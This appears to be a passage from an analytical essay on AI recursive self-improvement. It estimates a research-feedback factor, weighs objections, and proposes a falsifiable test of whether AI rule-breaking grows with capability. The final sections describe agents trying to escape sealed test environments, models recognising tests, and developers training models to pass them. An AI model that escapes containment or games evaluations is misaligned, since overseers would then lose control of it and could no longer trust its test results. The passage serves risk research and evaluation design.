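Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how fast research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Burtsev simulates several cases using invented values. In the case without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. If R_AI never exceeds about 0.2, that gap shrinks to 53 years. If it peaks at about 1.06, the gap is 12 years, and if it peaks at about 5, less than six months. So feedback can shorten the gap considerably without being self-sustaining, and there is no dramatic change when R_AI passes 1.

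He also finds that the critical point need not match any particular level of ability. It depends on how a company turns AI's contributions into better AI, so two companies with equally capable models could be on opposite sides of it. Two companies could also cross it together when each would be below it alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 and passes on enough of its improvements to add 0.4 to the other's. The combined number is 1.1, which an auditor who examined only one company would miss.

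Like the Higgs argument, these models give a measurable quantity and a critical value that no one chose. But they have no counterpart to the unitarity limit, because F can be above or below 1 and nothing forces it to reach 1. A measured value of 0.6 today would not rule out an acceleration next year.

### Estimating the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues have made a first attempt to measure F. They split it into three factors that one could in principle estimate separately.

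The first is λ/β, the return to research. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, extra effort only offsets the growing difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Past models suggest a factor of about 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on this index.

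The remaining factor is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. F reaches 1 if each point adds 1/6.5, or about 15%. The best evidence comes from Anthropic staff, who reported that AI made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly found any benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. F would then be about 0.6, and the acceleration would not sustain itself.

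The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and their work is only part of what research requires. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

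The conclusion also depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate of a threefold yearly gain, but they also list a tenfold estimate for the whole development process. If research effort still triples, the return to research becomes ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and F doubles.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | F if AI doubles productivity | F if AI quadruples it |
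|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Published estimates of the inputs therefore allow values above or below 1. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour.

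### Objections to the growth models

Some critics doubt that the loop is strong enough to matter. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, recent models have improved on other tests without adding much to research, and F is small. His reading is fair evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the next few years, because in Burtsev's model a company can pass the critical point well before anyone sees an acceleration.

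The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the assumptions about growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), pointing out that good ideas usually become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18. They made up for it by using far more people and money.

The growth models already include this effect as β, so it does not refute them. Chipmakers had to find their extra researchers outside the loop, whereas the models are used to examine whether better AI can supply them. Thorstad's stronger point is that rapid growth seldom lasts. World population had been growing ever faster when a model fitted to it in 1960 predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over 8 billion. The model had fitted the past well, but people then began to have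 fewer children.

AI research could slow for several reasons. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the apples within easy reach. Agents may quickly find the simple improvements and leave the hard ones to people. Or AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. F could be above 1 for a while, then fall below it as the other process becomes the bottleneck.

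None of these objections shows that F will stay below 1. Cunningham and Whitfill write in their METR note that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. But the objections make it hard to predict how long an acceleration would last, and a short one might have little effect outside AI companies.

### From speed to danger

A precise value of F would not settle the main dispute, because F measures how quickly AI improves, not what it does with its abilities. An AI that rapidly helped build its successors could remain obedient, and slow progress could still produce a dangerous AI.

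Progress may also speed up only in certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI methods from the broader ones that affect the rest of the world. AI can check its own work more easily in programming and mathematics than in most other fields, so an acceleration might begin there and spread slowly or not at all.

Faster AI progress could still increase the danger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. AI systems that build their successors can pass on their faults. Safety research, company rules and laws would also have less time to catch up.

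This bears most directly on Barnett and colleagues' claim that people can make AI safe by correcting each version. Suppose that finding and repairing a serious fault takes three months. If a new generation arrives every year, people can repair each one before the next. If one arrives every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, three more appear before the first repair is ready. Iteration could still work if AI also sped up the repairs, but its supporters would need to show that it did. A value of F well above 1 would make their claim harder to defend, but it wouldn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares were right.

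### What a test scale for danger would need

A usable test scale for a claim about danger would have to cover behaviour as well as ability. The claim's supporters would need to name the behaviour, say how often it should occur at a given level of ability, and explain how they calculated that level from earlier systems. Their opponents would have to predict something different. Both sides would have to say what they would give up if their prediction failed, and the test would have to avoid causing the harm in question.

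For example, suppose the claim is that AI agents break explicit rules more often as they become able to do longer tasks, and that developers' repairs do not keep up. An independent group measures how often agents try to leave a sealed test environment when they cannot finish a task honestly. Suppose it finds a rate of 1.25% for models with a time horizon of 20 hours and 2.5% for models with a horizon of 80 hours (these numbers are invented). The rate doubled while the horizon quadrupled, so if this pattern holds, the rate will reach 5% at 320 hours, about two months of work.

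The claim's supporters now commit to a rate of at least 5% at two months. Supporters of iteration, who expect repairs to carry over, commit to at most 1%. The group then tests a model with a two-month horizon on 1,000 new and varied tasks, using simulated targets so that an attack harms nobody. The first prediction implies about 50 or more attempted attacks, and the second about 10 or fewer. If both sides agree on a dividing line of 25, chance alone would put the result on the wrong side less than once in a thousand tests. A result near 25 would suggest that both predictions were wrong.

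This would share most features of the Higgs argument, but its critical point would rest on a pattern in past data, as a precision fit does, rather than on a law. The pattern could also fail to appear. In OpenAI's tests, the rate of rule-breaking fell from 56% to zero between two models, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The group would have to keep its tasks secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them, and it would need a way to check whether a model had recognised the test.

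Yudkowsky and Soares need not accept the wager. They expect an AI too weak to win a conflict to look obedient, so a low rate of rule-breaking at two months would not count against their view unless they agreed that obedience should break down before that point. The test would decide the narrower question of whether rule-breaking grows with ability faster than people can correct it, which both sides have reasons to care about.

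Someone would also have to extend the measuring scale, because a horizon of two months is about 20 times the longest that METR could measure reliably in May 2026. The obvious way is to pay skilled people to complete tasks of that length. At $150 an hour, one such task would cost about $50,000, and a set of 100 about $5 million.
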